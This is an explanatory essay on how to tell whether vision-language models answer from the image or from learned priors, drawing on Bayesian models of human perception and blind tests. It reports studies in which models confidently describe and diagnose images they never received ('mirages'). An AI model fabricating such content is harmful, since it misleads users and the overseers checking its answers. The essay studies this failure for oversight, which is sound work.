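# Telling prior-driven answers from evidence-driven answers in multimodal AI

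## What it means for an answer to come from the input

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to describe photographs, read charts and draft reports on medical scans. Each answer draws on both the image and what the model learned in training. These two sources are hard to tell apart because the answer usually reads the same whichever one produced it.

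When a user shows a model a photograph of a dog edited to have five legs and asks how many legs the animal has, the model will often answer "four". *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) found that models of that year almost never gave the right count for such animals. The same model also answers "four" for an ordinary photograph of a dog. That answer is correct, but a model that had learned only that dogs have four legs, and used nothing from the legs in the picture, would give it too. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about counting in general. When the usual count is also the correct one, accuracy cannot show whether the model counted or recalled. Claude Sonnet 5, with its reasoning mode off, scored 96.9% on the paper's ordinary images and 47.5% on altered versions of them.

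### From pixels to an answer

Most vision-language models join an image encoder to a language model. The encoder cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A small connecting network then converts these lists into image tokens, in the format the language model uses for words. A token is the unit a language model works on, which in text is a word or part of a word. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes patches 16 pixels wide and an upper limit on image tokens that the user can set between 70 and 1,120. In the Qwen 3 VL and Qwen 3.5 models, according to *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026), one token covers a region of 32 by 32 pixels. At that size, a photograph of 960 by 640 pixels becomes 600 tokens, and a thin leg in it may occupy only a handful of them. One version of Gemma 4 has no separate encoder and feeds patches to the language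 model through a single matrix multiplication.

The image tokens and the tokens of the question form one stream, and the language model computes from it a probability for every possible next token. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on these models, writes the probability of a whole answer as

p(t₁, …, tₙ | v) = ∏ᵢ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, v)

where v stands for the image tokens and t₁ to tₙ for the text. With a one-word answer, this comes down to how probable "four" is against "five" and the other candidates, given the picture and the question.

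In most current models, the image comes before the question, and a token can draw only on the tokens before it. As *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) points out, the network therefore computes its image tokens without any information about what the user will ask. It cannot process the legs in more detail when the question is about legs. Any visual information needed for the answer must already be in the image tokens, and the later text tokens have to retrieve it from there.

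The formula has conditions other than v, so without v it still yields a full set of probabilities, those of a language model that has read only the question. Training does not always discourage the model from relying on text alone. According to the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026), developers score the model only on the text it predicts. When the earlier text already makes the next words predictable, using the image therefore does little to improve the score. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) argued that regularities in language and in the world are an easier signal to learn from than pixels.

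### Where a prior comes from

A prior is the answer a model favours before it uses the evidence it is given. Models learn several kinds of priors in training.

The dog example involves world knowledge, which can also help answer questions that seem to need a picture. *Ill-Posed by Design*, a 2026 paper on estimating real-world measurements from single photographs, used ChatGPT 5.5 with only text input as its baseline. On one of the two sets of photographs, no openly available vision-language model given the image beat ChatGPT without it. A model can also draw on world knowledge without a cue in the question's wording. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced "parrot" with "animal" in their questions, accuracy barely changed, which suggests that recognising the parrot in the picture was enough for the model to recall the usual count.

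A model can also guess the answer from the wording of the question. Goyal and colleagues studied VQA, a large collection of questions that people had written about photographs, and found that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" gave an accuracy of 87%. For questions beginning "Is there a clock", the answer was "yes" 98% of the time. This happened because people wrote their questions while looking at the photographs, so they tended to ask about things that were there.

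A model can also rely on how often each answer occurs. In the same collection, "tennis" was correct for 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those beginning "How many". Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, measured how much models relied on these frequencies. They reshuffled the collection so that the common answers differed between training and test, but the kind of photographs did not. The accuracy of the best model they tried fell from 61% to 34%.

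A model may also remember a particular famous picture. The models that Vo and colleagues tested could name well-known optical illusions, state the question usually asked about each, and give the textbook answer. A correct answer about such a figure may therefore come entirely from memory, not from the lines in the image.

These sources need different remedies. Goyal and colleagues rebuilt the VQA collection so that most questions came with two similar photographs and two different answers, which makes wording and answer frequency much less useful for guessing. This worked less well against world knowledge. For 22% of the questions, their workers could not find a second photograph that changed the answer among the 24 they were shown, and "What color is the banana?" was a typical case. Most bananas in photographs are yellow, so getting a picture that contradicts world knowledge usually requires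 altering one.

### Definitions

Evidence here means the part of the current input that bears on the answer, such as the pixels showing the dog's legs. If that evidence changed to support another answer, an evidence-driven answer would change with it, while a prior-driven answer would stay the same. Both definitions depend on what the model would answer if the input changed, not on the reasons it gives for its answer.

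We can apply these labels to the image of the ordinary dog by adding a fifth leg and changing nothing else. If the model's answer changes from "four" to "five", the original answer was evidence-driven. If it stays "four", the original answer was prior-driven, even though it was correct. If it changes to "three", the edit affected the answer but the model miscounted, so the case fits neither label.

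Deleting the evidence is a weaker test than changing it. If a dog's legs are blanked out of an image, "four" is still the best guess, and a model that had counted them in the original might reasonably give the same answer. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) tests both interventions inside the network. Cutting off access to the image lowered accuracy. Replacing the image's internal states with altered ones moved answers towards the new content, which is much closer to what "evidence-driven" means.

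The change also has to be to the relevant part of the image. A prior-driven "four" can depend heavily on the picture, since replacing the dog with a bird would probably change the answer to "two", but it doesn't depend on the legs. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), models often still said an object was present after the experimenters had removed it, apparently because the rest of the scene suggested it. Vo and colleagues saw something similar in grids where one cell broke the pattern. The models tended to report what the surrounding cells implied. These answers come from the image in a loose sense, but they are prior-driven by the definition above, because the object or cell in question could change without changing the answer.

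*Evidence-RL* (2026), which presents a training method, turns this requirement into a number. For a region of the image it takes

s = log p(answer | image, question) − log p(answer | image without the region, question)

If blanking the legs lowers the probability of "four" from 0.90 to 0.85, s is about 0.06, and the legs hardly mattered. If the probability falls to 0.09, s is 2.3. Blanking any patch may disturb the network a little, so the method compares s with the drops from blanking patches of the same size elsewhere in the image.

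It is hard to know which region to alter. *Don't Just Look, Intervene* (2026) searches for regions that change a model's answers when altered. On counting questions, the search sometimes picks out the background, because editing it can add objects to count. Medical images pose the opposite problem. In *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn that a valid negative or widespread finding may hardly change after a local edit. For example, "no focal consolidation" (no patch of airless, filled-in lung) is based on the whole lung field, so hiding one corner leaves most of the evidence visible.

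### A matter of degree

Suppose that, before taking the visible legs into account, a model favours "four" over "five" by 99 to 1, and that the pixels of the five-legged dog favour "five" by 20 to 1. If the model multiplies these odds, it still favours "four" by about 5 to 1. The evidence has had a substantial effect, lowering the probability of "four" from 99% to 83%, but the model's answer is the same. A clearer picture that favoured "five" by 200 to 1 would change the answer to "five". The definitions sort answers into two groups, but reliance on the evidence is a matter of degree. It also has more than one component. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, separate how strong the evidence is from how heavily the model weighs it.

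The same arithmetic shows why the ordinary dog is so uninformative. The prior favours "four" by 99 to 1 and the pixels favour it by, say, 20 to 1, so the combined odds are 1,980 to 1. Either source alone would be enough to produce "four", so the answer doesn't show which one was responsible, and asking which one "really" produced it may have no good answer. An overseer can still establish whether the answer would have followed the evidence in other cases.

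*Evidence-RL* sampled groups of responses to counting questions and scored each response by how much it depended on the relevant region. In 90% of the groups, responses that gave the same answer received different scores. Some of that variation may come from differences in wording, but it fits the idea that identical answers can depend on the evidence to different degrees.

### Three failures that look alike

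When a model answers "four" for the five-legged dog, the error may have occurred at any of several points, and the answer alone does not show which.

The network may never have encoded the evidence. The extra leg may have been too thin, blurred or well hidden behind another leg for the image tokens to distinguish this dog from a normal one. In that case, later stages cannot recover the detail.

The network may instead have encoded the fifth leg, but the prior outweighed it. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, tested for this in ten models by measuring how much each model's internal state differed between, for example, a blue banana and a yellow one. In most models the difference was about as large when the model answered "yellow" for the blue banana as when it answered "blue", so the models had encoded the colour in both cases.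 *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) reports a similar result based on models' answers rather than their internal states. Even when models had correctly answered a series of questions about the visual evidence, their final accuracy was lower if the text strongly favoured one answer, and rewording the text to favour it less could change the decision.

The remaining possibility is that the model never used the evidence. Either the image tokens encode the fifth leg but the computation that produces the answer uses nothing from them, or there are no image tokens because no image arrived. If the evidence was used but outweighed, making the fifth leg larger and plainer raises the probability of "five" even before the answer changes, whereas it has no such effect if the evidence was unused. The boundary is not sharp, though. Alzahrani and colleagues found that in one Qwen model the counted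 parts received 35% more attention (the weight with which one token draws on another) when the answer was right than when it was wrong, which looks more like partial neglect than a complete failure to use the evidence.

Veikherman and colleagues estimated how often the needed evidence was present but went unused. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to read an object and its colour, material or shape from the image tokens, then applied it to questions that the models had got wrong. They estimated that the evidence was present in 84% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's, with cautious lower bounds of 77.5% and 61%. Both models are small and well behind current ones, and the questions were simple. The figures also don't distinguish evidence that was outweighed from evidence that the model never consulted. Still, they make it risky to assume that a model that answers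 wrongly about a picture has failed to register what it shows.

### Why an overseer needs the distinction

An overseer here is anyone responsible for checking a model's answers before someone acts on them. Each failure needs a different response. A sharper image may fix an encoding failure, but it will help less if the model's prior is very strong, and it won't help if the image never reaches the model.

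That last case is realistic. Suppose a patient photographs a mole, the upload fails without notice, and the model receives only the question. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models often respond to a missing picture by describing one, and that melanoma is among the diagnoses they commonly offer. The reply reads as if it were about a real lesion, so a reviewer who checks it for medical plausibility will probably pass it. If the model diagnoses melanoma and the patient does have one, the diagnosis is correct, just as "four" is correct for the ordinary dog. But the model could give the same diagnosis to a patient whose mole is harmless and whose photograph also failed to upload, and it would be wrong.

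Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing a model's answers with and without the image. They argue that if the answers do not meaningfully change, the model is not basing them on the image. This inference is sound for a set of images whose correct answers differ. It proves little for a single image, since "benign" may be both the usual answer and what the image shows.

Longer outputs have to be checked phrase by phrase. Zou and colleagues note that one fluent radiology report can mix phrases that the scan supports with phrases that are merely typical of such reports. A tool that marks a plausible region of the scan for each phrase cannot distinguish the two, because it can also find a region for an unsupported phrase. The overseer has to ask whether each phrase would have been different if the scan had been different.

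## How Bayesian models of perception separate prior from evidence

Psychologists faced this problem long before vision-language models existed. A person's report of what they see also mixes present input with expectation, and the report alone does not show how much each contributed. The most developed method for separating them treats perception as inference by Bayes' rule, which gives the way to revise a probability in light of new evidence. Hermann von Helmholtz had already described perception in the nineteenth century as a best guess about the world, made from sensory input and past experience.

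### Bayes' rule in log-odds

For an image v and two candidate answers, five legs and four legs, Bayes' rule is a sum of logarithms:

log [P(five | v) / P(four | v)] = log [P(v | five) / P(v | four)] + log [P(five) / P(four)]

The left side is the log-odds of "five" after the observer sees the image. The middle term, which Barua and colleagues call the Bayes factor, compares how probable this image would be if the dog had five legs with how probable it would be if the dog had four. The last term is the prior log-odds. Each further piece of independent evidence adds another term.

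The earlier example of the five-legged dog multiplied odds, but this form adds their logarithms. If an observer's prior favours "four" by 999 to 1, the natural log-odds for "five" are −6.9. Pixels that favour "five" by 100 to 1 add 4.6. The sum is −2.3, or about 10 to 1 for "four".

This is an ideal observer, meaning that it makes the best possible use of the information it has. If its prior matches how rare five-legged dogs are among the pictures it sees, "four" will be right in about ten of every eleven cases with pixels like these. It fails on a test made of edited pictures because five-legged dogs are far more common there than its prior assumes. An observer that knew half the test pictures were edited would start from even odds and, from the same pixels, answer "five" with 99% confidence.

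A canonical answer to a counterfactual image is therefore weak evidence that the observer ignored the image, because even an ideal observer, which uses the evidence fully, can give a prior-driven answer. A second, independent view of equal strength would add another 4.6 to the sum and change the ideal observer's answer to "five".

### Why one response cannot identify the prior

Many judgements concern an amount, such as a length or a speed. Suppose Ana is estimating the length of a line. Her measurement m is the true length plus random noise with standard deviation σm. From experience she expects lengths to follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σp. Her best estimate lies between the measurement and the expected length:

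estimate = w·m + (1 − w)·μ, where w = σp² / (σp² + σm²)

The weight w on the measurement falls as the measurement gets noisier and rises as the prior gets vaguer.

Ana expects a line to be 10 cm long, measures 12 cm and reports 10.4 cm. Her report lies a fifth of the way from expectation to measurement, so w is 0.2. If her prior has a standard deviation of 0.5 cm and her noise 1 cm, the formula gives 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. Ben has the same expectation and measurement, but his prior has a standard deviation of 1 cm and his noise 2 cm. His weight is also 1/5, so he reports 10.4 cm too. Ben's prior is weaker than Ana's, but his measurements are noisier in the same proportion. The weight depends only on the ratio of the two standard deviations, so one response cannot show how strong a person's prior is. Statisticians call it an identification problem when different hidden quantities predict the same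 data.

Making the line clearer does not distinguish Ana from Ben, because if the noise halves for both, w rises to 0.5 for both. The rise does show that they are weighing evidence, since w would stay at 0.2 for a person who moved every answer four-fifths of the way towards 10 cm out of habit. To tell Ana and Ben apart, an experimenter needs the noise in centimetres, which can be estimated from repeated trials. Over many showings of the same line, Ana's reports have a standard deviation of w·σm = 0.2 cm and Ben's have one of 0.4 cm. Once the noise is known, the experimenter can calculate the width of the prior from w.

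Psychophysics, the study of how judgements change when an experimenter changes a stimulus in controlled steps, relies on both varying the reliability of the evidence and measuring the noise separately.

### Predicting the weights of vision and touch

Ernst and Banks (2002) gave the standard demonstration. Four observers judged the height of a horizontal bar, which averaged 55 mm. They saw the bar in a three-dimensional display, felt it between finger and thumb through force-feedback devices, or did both. The experimenters made vision less reliable by randomly shifting the display's dots in depth, with four levels of noise.

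They began with each sense alone. An observer's discrimination threshold, the height difference at which 84% of judgements go the right way, is proportional to the noise in the underlying estimate. For touch it was about 8.5% of the bar's height. For vision it rose from 4% in the clean display to 20% in the noisiest. If the two senses have independent noise, the most precise combination weights each by its reliability, so the thresholds T for vision (V) and touch (H) predict the weight on vision:

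w_V = T_H² / (T_V² + T_H²)

With these rounded thresholds, the predicted weight is 0.82 for the clean display and 0.15 for the noisiest.

Ernst and Banks then made the visible and felt heights of a bar differ by up to 6 mm. If the visible height is 58 mm and the felt height is 52 mm, and an observer judges the bar to be as tall as an ordinary bar of 56.8 mm, the weight on vision is 0.8. The measured weights were close to the predicted ones, and the weight on vision fell as the visual noise rose. Because the noise level changed at random from trial to trial, the observers must have set their weights within the one second that each bar was present.

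Observers also discriminated heights more finely with both senses than with either alone, by about the predicted amount. This rules out the simpler explanation that they relied on vision in some trials and touch in others, which could produce an intermediate weight on average but would not improve precision.

Ernst and Banks assumed a uniform prior, under which all heights are equally probable beforehand, rather than measuring one. The same arithmetic works for a Gaussian prior, which enters the estimate exactly as another cue would, with a reliability of 1/σp².

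### Recovering a prior for slow motion

Experimenters cannot present a prior on its own, as they can present touch without vision, so they have to infer its strength from behaviour. The best-studied case is speed perception, in which people see a low-contrast pattern as moving more slowly than a high-contrast one at the same speed. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, derived this and several other illusions from the assumptions that measurements of motion are noisy and that slow motions are more common than fast ones. Low contrast makes the measurement less reliable, so the estimate moves towards the prior's peak at zero speed.

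Weiss and colleagues consider the case of a rhombus that moves horizontally. A straight edge reveals only the part of its motion at right angles to itself, so an observer has to combine several edges to find the true direction. A thin rhombus appears to move horizontally at high contrast and diagonally at low contrast. The diagonal motion is slower, and when the measurements are vague it fits them almost as well as the true motion does, so the prior for slower motion determines what the observer sees. A fat rhombus appears to move horizontally at both contrasts because its edges point in more widely different directions and constrain the motion more tightly. The model reproduces this pattern with one adjustable number, and it still did so when Weiss and colleagues varied that number a hundredfold.

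The model's adjustable number is the ratio of the measurement noise to the width of the prior. Doubling both leaves the ratio, and therefore the estimate, unchanged. The illusions are therefore consistent with a prior for slow motion, but they don't show how strong it is or what shape it has. Weiss and colleagues acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for the Gaussian shape they assumed.

Stocker and Simoncelli (2006), in *Noise characteristics and prior expectations in human visual speed perception*, broke the tie by using the variability of people's choices. Five people watched two drifting striped patterns side by side for a second and picked the faster one. The patterns varied in speed and contrast over 72 conditions, with 80 trials in each. The speed at which two patterns look equally fast reveals the bias, and the steepness with which choices change around that speed reveals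 the noise. For a prior that is smooth compared with the noise,

bias = a·σ² and variance of perceived speed ≈ σ²

where σ is the noise and a is the slope of the logarithm of the prior at that speed. Dividing the bias by the variance gives the slope. If perceived speed falls short by 0.1 units on average and has a variance of 0.04, the slope is −2.5, so the prior is falling steeply there. Adding up the slopes from one speed to the next rebuilds the whole curve.

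For all five people, the recovered prior was highest at the slowest speed tested and fell as speed increased. It gave fast motions much more probability than a Gaussian does. The model, with 18 parameters, fitted the choices nearly as well as separate curves for every condition, which needed 144. Earlier models with a Gaussian prior fitted significantly worse.

The recovered prior depends on the assumption that low contrast affects perceived speed only by adding noise. Yu, Kemp and Domini (2026) tested this assumption in a conference abstract, *Does contrast modulate estimation noise in visual speed perception?* They compared a high-contrast pattern with a low-contrast one, keeping the speed of one fixed and adjusting the other. If low contrast only adds noise, the patterns should be equally hard to tell apart whichever one is adjusted, since the total noise is the same. But thresholds were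 smaller when the adjusted pattern had high contrast. Yu and colleagues suggest that low contrast flattens the response to speed, so that a given change in the stimulus produces a smaller change in what people perceive. If they are right, a faint pattern could look slow even without a prior. The same doubt applies to experiments that blur or dim an input to make it less reliable, because doing so may also shift what the observer measures.

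### When the conflict is too large

Averaging two cues makes sense only if they concern the same thing. People hear a ventriloquist's voice as coming from the puppet's mouth, but a voice from the far side of the room has no such effect. Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, modelled an observer who works out whether a flash and a sound share a cause as well as where each one is. The observer starts with a prior probability of a common cause, p_common, and updates it by Bayes' rule from the seen position x_V and the heard position x_A:

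P(common | x_V, x_A) = p_common·P(x_V, x_A | common) / [p_common·P(x_V, x_A | common) + (1 − p_common)·P(x_V, x_A | separate)]

The final estimate of the sound's position is a weighted average of two estimates, one assuming a common cause and the other assuming separate causes. Each is weighted by the probability that its assumption is true.

Nineteen people saw a brief flash, heard a brief noise, or both, at any of five positions from 10° left to 10° right, and reported where each had been. The fitted noise was about 2.1° for vision and 9.2° for hearing. The prior on position had a standard deviation of 12.3° around straight ahead, and the prior probability of a common cause, p_common, was 0.28. With these values, the probability of a common cause is 39% when the flash and the sound both register straight ahead, and 8% when the flash registers 10° to the right and the sound 10° to the left.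 In the second case, a model that always fuses the cues would place the sound 8.7° to the right, close to the flash. The causal-inference model places it 5.2° to the left, close to its estimate of 6.4° left for the sound alone.

This model accounted for 97% of the variance in people's responses, while a model that always fuses accounted for 56%. People's behaviour also changes gradually as the gap widens. *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, a 2026 review, describes partial combination at intermediate distances, whereas an observer using fixed rules to choose between fusing and separating would switch abruptly.

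A very large conflict may therefore measure whether an observer discards a cue rather than how much weight the cue normally has. Ernst and Banks, who expected that larger conflicts might lead people to discount one of the senses, kept theirs within 11% of the bar's height, and none of their observers noticed them. A fifth leg on a dog is a large conflict, and an observer might reasonably conclude that the leg belongs to another dog standing behind the first and leave it out of the count.

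Körding and colleagues also explained a result from an earlier experiment, in which people said on each trial whether the flash and the sound had one cause. When people reported two causes, they tended to place the sound farther from the flash than it was, as though the flash had repelled it. The model produces the same pattern without any repulsion. People report two causes mostly when noise has pushed the heard position away from the flash, so selecting those trials also selects that error. An analyst who sorts answers by whether the observer noticed a conflict can create an effect in the same way.

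### Sensitivity and criterion

Choices between two categories call for a different pair of measures. Show an observer a mixture of ordinary and five-legged dogs. The hit rate H is the share of five-legged dogs that it calls five-legged, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of ordinary dogs that it calls five-legged. Signal detection theory turns these into two numbers:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)
c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

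Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The sensitivity d′ measures how well the observer distinguishes the two kinds of dog. The criterion c measures the observer's bias towards one response, whatever the picture contains. A positive c means a bias against answering "five".

An even-handed observer with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2 and a c of 0. A cautious observer with 50% hits and 2.3% false alarms has a d′ of 0 − (−2) = 2 and a c of 1. The two observers tell four-legged from five-legged dogs equally well, but the cautious one needs more evidence before it says "five", so it gets only 50% of the five-legged dogs right, against 84%. For an ideal observer that treats both errors as equally bad, d′ times c is the prior log-odds for "four". For the cautious observer, that product is 2, or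 odds of about 7 to 1.

In this scheme, a stronger prior moves the criterion (c) and poorer evidence lowers d′. Counterfactual images alone cannot separate the two, because the false-alarm rate comes from ordinary images. The criterion is also ambiguous, because an observer who expects four legs can have the same c as one who has learned that a wrong "five" is penalized.

### Estimating prior weight person by person

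Researchers can also create a prior in the laboratory and measure how heavily each person relies on it. In the conditioned-hallucination task, people look at an image and listen for a faint tone. Early in the task the tone usually accompanies the image, so people come to expect it. Later, more and more trials show the image without the tone, and reporting a tone on one of these trials counts as a conditioned hallucination. *Computerized Assessment of Psychosis Risk* describes a version with a checkerboard image and 12 blocks of 30 trials. The experimenters first find the tone levels that each person detects 75%, 50% and 25% of the time, so that the tones are equally hard for everyone to detect.

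Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017), in *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*, gave such a task to four groups that differed in whether their members heard voices and whether they were seeking treatment. People who heard voices were significantly more susceptible to the conditioned hallucinations, whether or not they were seeking treatment.

A count of false alarms would show only that voice-hearers have a lower criterion for reporting tones. The computational model that researchers fit to this task uses each person's sequence of trials to estimate how strongly they should expect a tone at each point and how much weight they give that expectation relative to the sound. Martin, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations*, fitted it to data from 447 people who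 had learned to associate tones with pictures of spiders or flowers. Their version has separate parameters for the speed of learning and for random responding, which distinguishes careless participants from those with a heavy prior. They also cite brain imaging in which tone-responsive regions were active during conditioned hallucinations, which is evidence against the idea that people merely say "yes" more readily.

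In log-odds terms, the prior weight multiplies the prior term, which makes it hard to identify the two separately. Prior odds of 10 to 1 that count double have the same effect as prior odds of 100 to 1 that count once. The task reduces this problem because the experimenters decide how often image and tone go together, so they know what there was to learn. But they do not control what people expected before the task. *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* cites studies in which hallucination-prone people seem to have a general expectation of speech in noisy sounds but do not rely especially on the experiment's own cues. *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability* found that versions of the strong-prior theory based on slow learning failed its criteria for a good model, and it suggests a bias that existed before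 the task as a possible alternative. An older review, *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis*, found support for both weak and strong priors.

Prior weight is therefore most useful for comparing people who did the same task under the same model. It is a poor measure of how much someone relies on priors in general.

### Objections

Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, objected that Bayesian modellers often choose a prior because it fits the behaviour, without measuring the environment that supposedly produced that prior. If modellers can always find a prior that fits, their theory explains very little. Stocker and Simoncelli concede part of this. If their participants had seen faint, fast patterns as speeding up, the same model could have fitted the result with a prior that rises at high speeds.

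A prior invented to fit one set of responses is unlikely to fit responses from another task, so the best check is to estimate the prior in one task and test it in another. Liu, Holland and colleagues (2026) did this in *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference*, with 15 people who completed 3,000 trials each. They estimated the shape of each person's noise and prior from trials with only a light or only a sound. They then kept those shapes almost fixed while fitting trials with both, and the model described the new data far better than one with conventional Gaussian assumptions.

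In the same experiment, the fitted noise was 1.1 to 1.6 times higher when people used both senses than when they used one, perhaps because they had to divide their attention. Noise measured on one source alone may therefore be too low, which would make the weights predicted from it somewhat inaccurate. Several mathematical forms of the prior also fitted about equally well, so Liu and colleagues commit only to its general shape, a narrow central peak with broad tails.

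In *Suboptimality in Perceptual Decision Making*, Rahnev and Denison (2018) argued against the assumption that observers are ideal. They listed many tasks in which people fall short, and urged researchers to stop debating optimality and to specify what an observer expects, how it represents its noise, which errors it tries to avoid and how it decides. One common shortfall is underestimating one's own noise. *Humans use underestimates of auditory spatial and temporal uncertainty for perceptual inference* reports this in hearing, based on a comparison of models with accurate and inaccurate beliefs about that noise. An observer who underestimates their noise gives too much weight to the measurement. If Ben's noise is 2 cm but he takes it to be 1 cm, he gives his measurement a weight of 0.5 instead of the ideal 0.2. An experimenter who assumed that Ben was ideal would conclude that his prior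 had a standard deviation of 2 cm, twice its real width.

This objection matters less if the ideal observer is used as a benchmark. Ernst and Banks's formula gives the ideal weight for each cue, and any departure from those weights is a finding. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, used it this way for neural networks and found that the weights changed with reliability at only 11 to 82% of the ideal rate. Measuring the prior from a single biased response still requires separate evidence about the noise and about what the observer believes the noise to be.

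The size-weight illusion is harder to explain with a Bayesian model because people's judgements move away from the prior. When people lift two objects of equal weight and different size, the smaller one feels heavier. Larger objects usually weigh more, so a simple Bayesian observer would combine that expectation with the equal sensations from its hands and judge the larger object to be heavier. In *The size-weight illusion is not anti-Bayesian after all*, Peters, Ma and Shams (2016) proposed a model in which people also infer the objects' relative density, which reverses the predicted error. The model accounts for the illusion, but it uses some of the freedom that Jones and Love criticised, since the modellers knew the direction of the illusion before they built it. The illusion is a reason to check which way a known expectation moves an unfamiliar observer's answers before using the size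 of that shift to estimate a prior.

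## Taking the evidence away

The simplest way to check whether a model's answers depend on its images is to ask the same questions without the images, which researchers call a blind test. Anyone who can send questions to a model can run one, because it requires no image editing or access to the network's internals. The test reveals more about a set of questions than about any single answer.

### How the test works

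Suppose an overseer has 100 multiple-choice questions about photographs and knows the right answers. The model answers them all with the photographs attached, then again with the same instructions, options and settings but no photographs. If it gets 80 right with the photographs and 60 without them, the photographs added 20 percentage points to its accuracy. The overseer should count refusals separately, because otherwise a model that refuses to answer because the photograph is missing would look like one that guesses badly.

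Comparing individual answers also shows changes that cancel out in the totals. The model might have got 55 questions right both times, 25 only with the photograph and 5 only without it. The photograph then changed whether the model was right on 30 questions, although the total rose by only 20, and on five of them it made the answer wrong. Some of these changes may be random, since a model that samples its words can answer the same question differently on two runs. Running the questions twice with photographs shows how many changes to expect from sampling alone. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses a comparison of this kind to label individual answers, then looks for signs of the label in the model's internal activity.

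Blind testing developed alongside visual question answering. The two rebuilt versions of the VQA collection described earlier, Goyal and colleagues' paired photographs (2017) and Agrawal and colleagues' reshuffled answers (2018), made it harder to guess answers from the text. *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?* (2021) compared removing the whole image with removing only the region that matched a phrase. *Seeing Is Not Reasoning* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two later benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, called MMStar and MMMU-Pro. The MMStar researchers found that models could answer roughly half the questions in six popular benchmarks without the image. Another group built MMMU-Pro by filtering such questions out of an older benchmark, MMMU.

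### Confident answers about missing images

A blind test also shows whether a model detects that the image is missing. To test this, Asadi and colleagues built Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates. Each question is about an image that the experimenters never sent. They used GPT-5 to check whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. If a response did neither, they counted it as a mirage, a confident description of an input the model never received.

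All the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Asked how many people were in a crowd, Gemini-3-Pro answered ninety-eight. When GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were asked the same question about a tissue slide, GPT-5 identified kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle, and both cited structures typical of the tissue they had named.

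These mirage rates depend heavily on the prompt as well as the model. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models' rates rose to between 90 and 100%. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B blank or wrong images and found that an instruction to answer directly raised its mirage rate from 45% to 90%.

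The problem persists in models newer than those in the original study. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, with black or unrelated images. They report mirage rates of 57 to 75%, but these are percentages of all test cases, including the quarter that had the correct image. The highest possible rate was therefore 75%, and even the best model answered about 76% of the questions it should have declined. Asking the model to classify the image before answering helped the more capable models but did little for the weaker ones.

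Ahmed and colleagues trace the behaviour to training. They show that the best model that ignores images falls short of the best model that uses them, on the standard training objective, by exactly

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where H is the uncertainty about the answer A, given either the question Q alone or the question and the image V. Suppose that 95% of the bananas in the training questions are yellow, the rest are green, and the image always settles which. Reading the image then saves 0.20 units of loss per question, against 0.69 for a question with two equally likely answers. Ordinary training data also contains no missing or mismatched images, so a model never learns from it to decline.

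### How much accuracy survives

Asadi and colleagues then tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro without images on six benchmarks, three covering general knowledge and video and three covering medicine and microscopy. For each model on each benchmark, they computed a mirage score, the accuracy without images divided by the accuracy with them. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy without the images. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

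They also state that in every pairing, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. Counts elsewhere in the paper conflict with this. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, Gemini-3-Pro answered 335 of the 1,042 questions (32%) correctly without images and 68.8% with them, so it kept 47% of its accuracy. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert-level medical questions, it kept 49%. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro kept between 63% and 75% on the three benchmarks for which the paper gives counts.

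Some of the remaining accuracy comes from familiarity with the benchmarks. Adding the benchmark's name to the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's blind accuracy, which suggests that the model had learned patterns specific to the benchmark's questions, or even some of the questions themselves. The standard prompts in the six-benchmark experiment all included the name.

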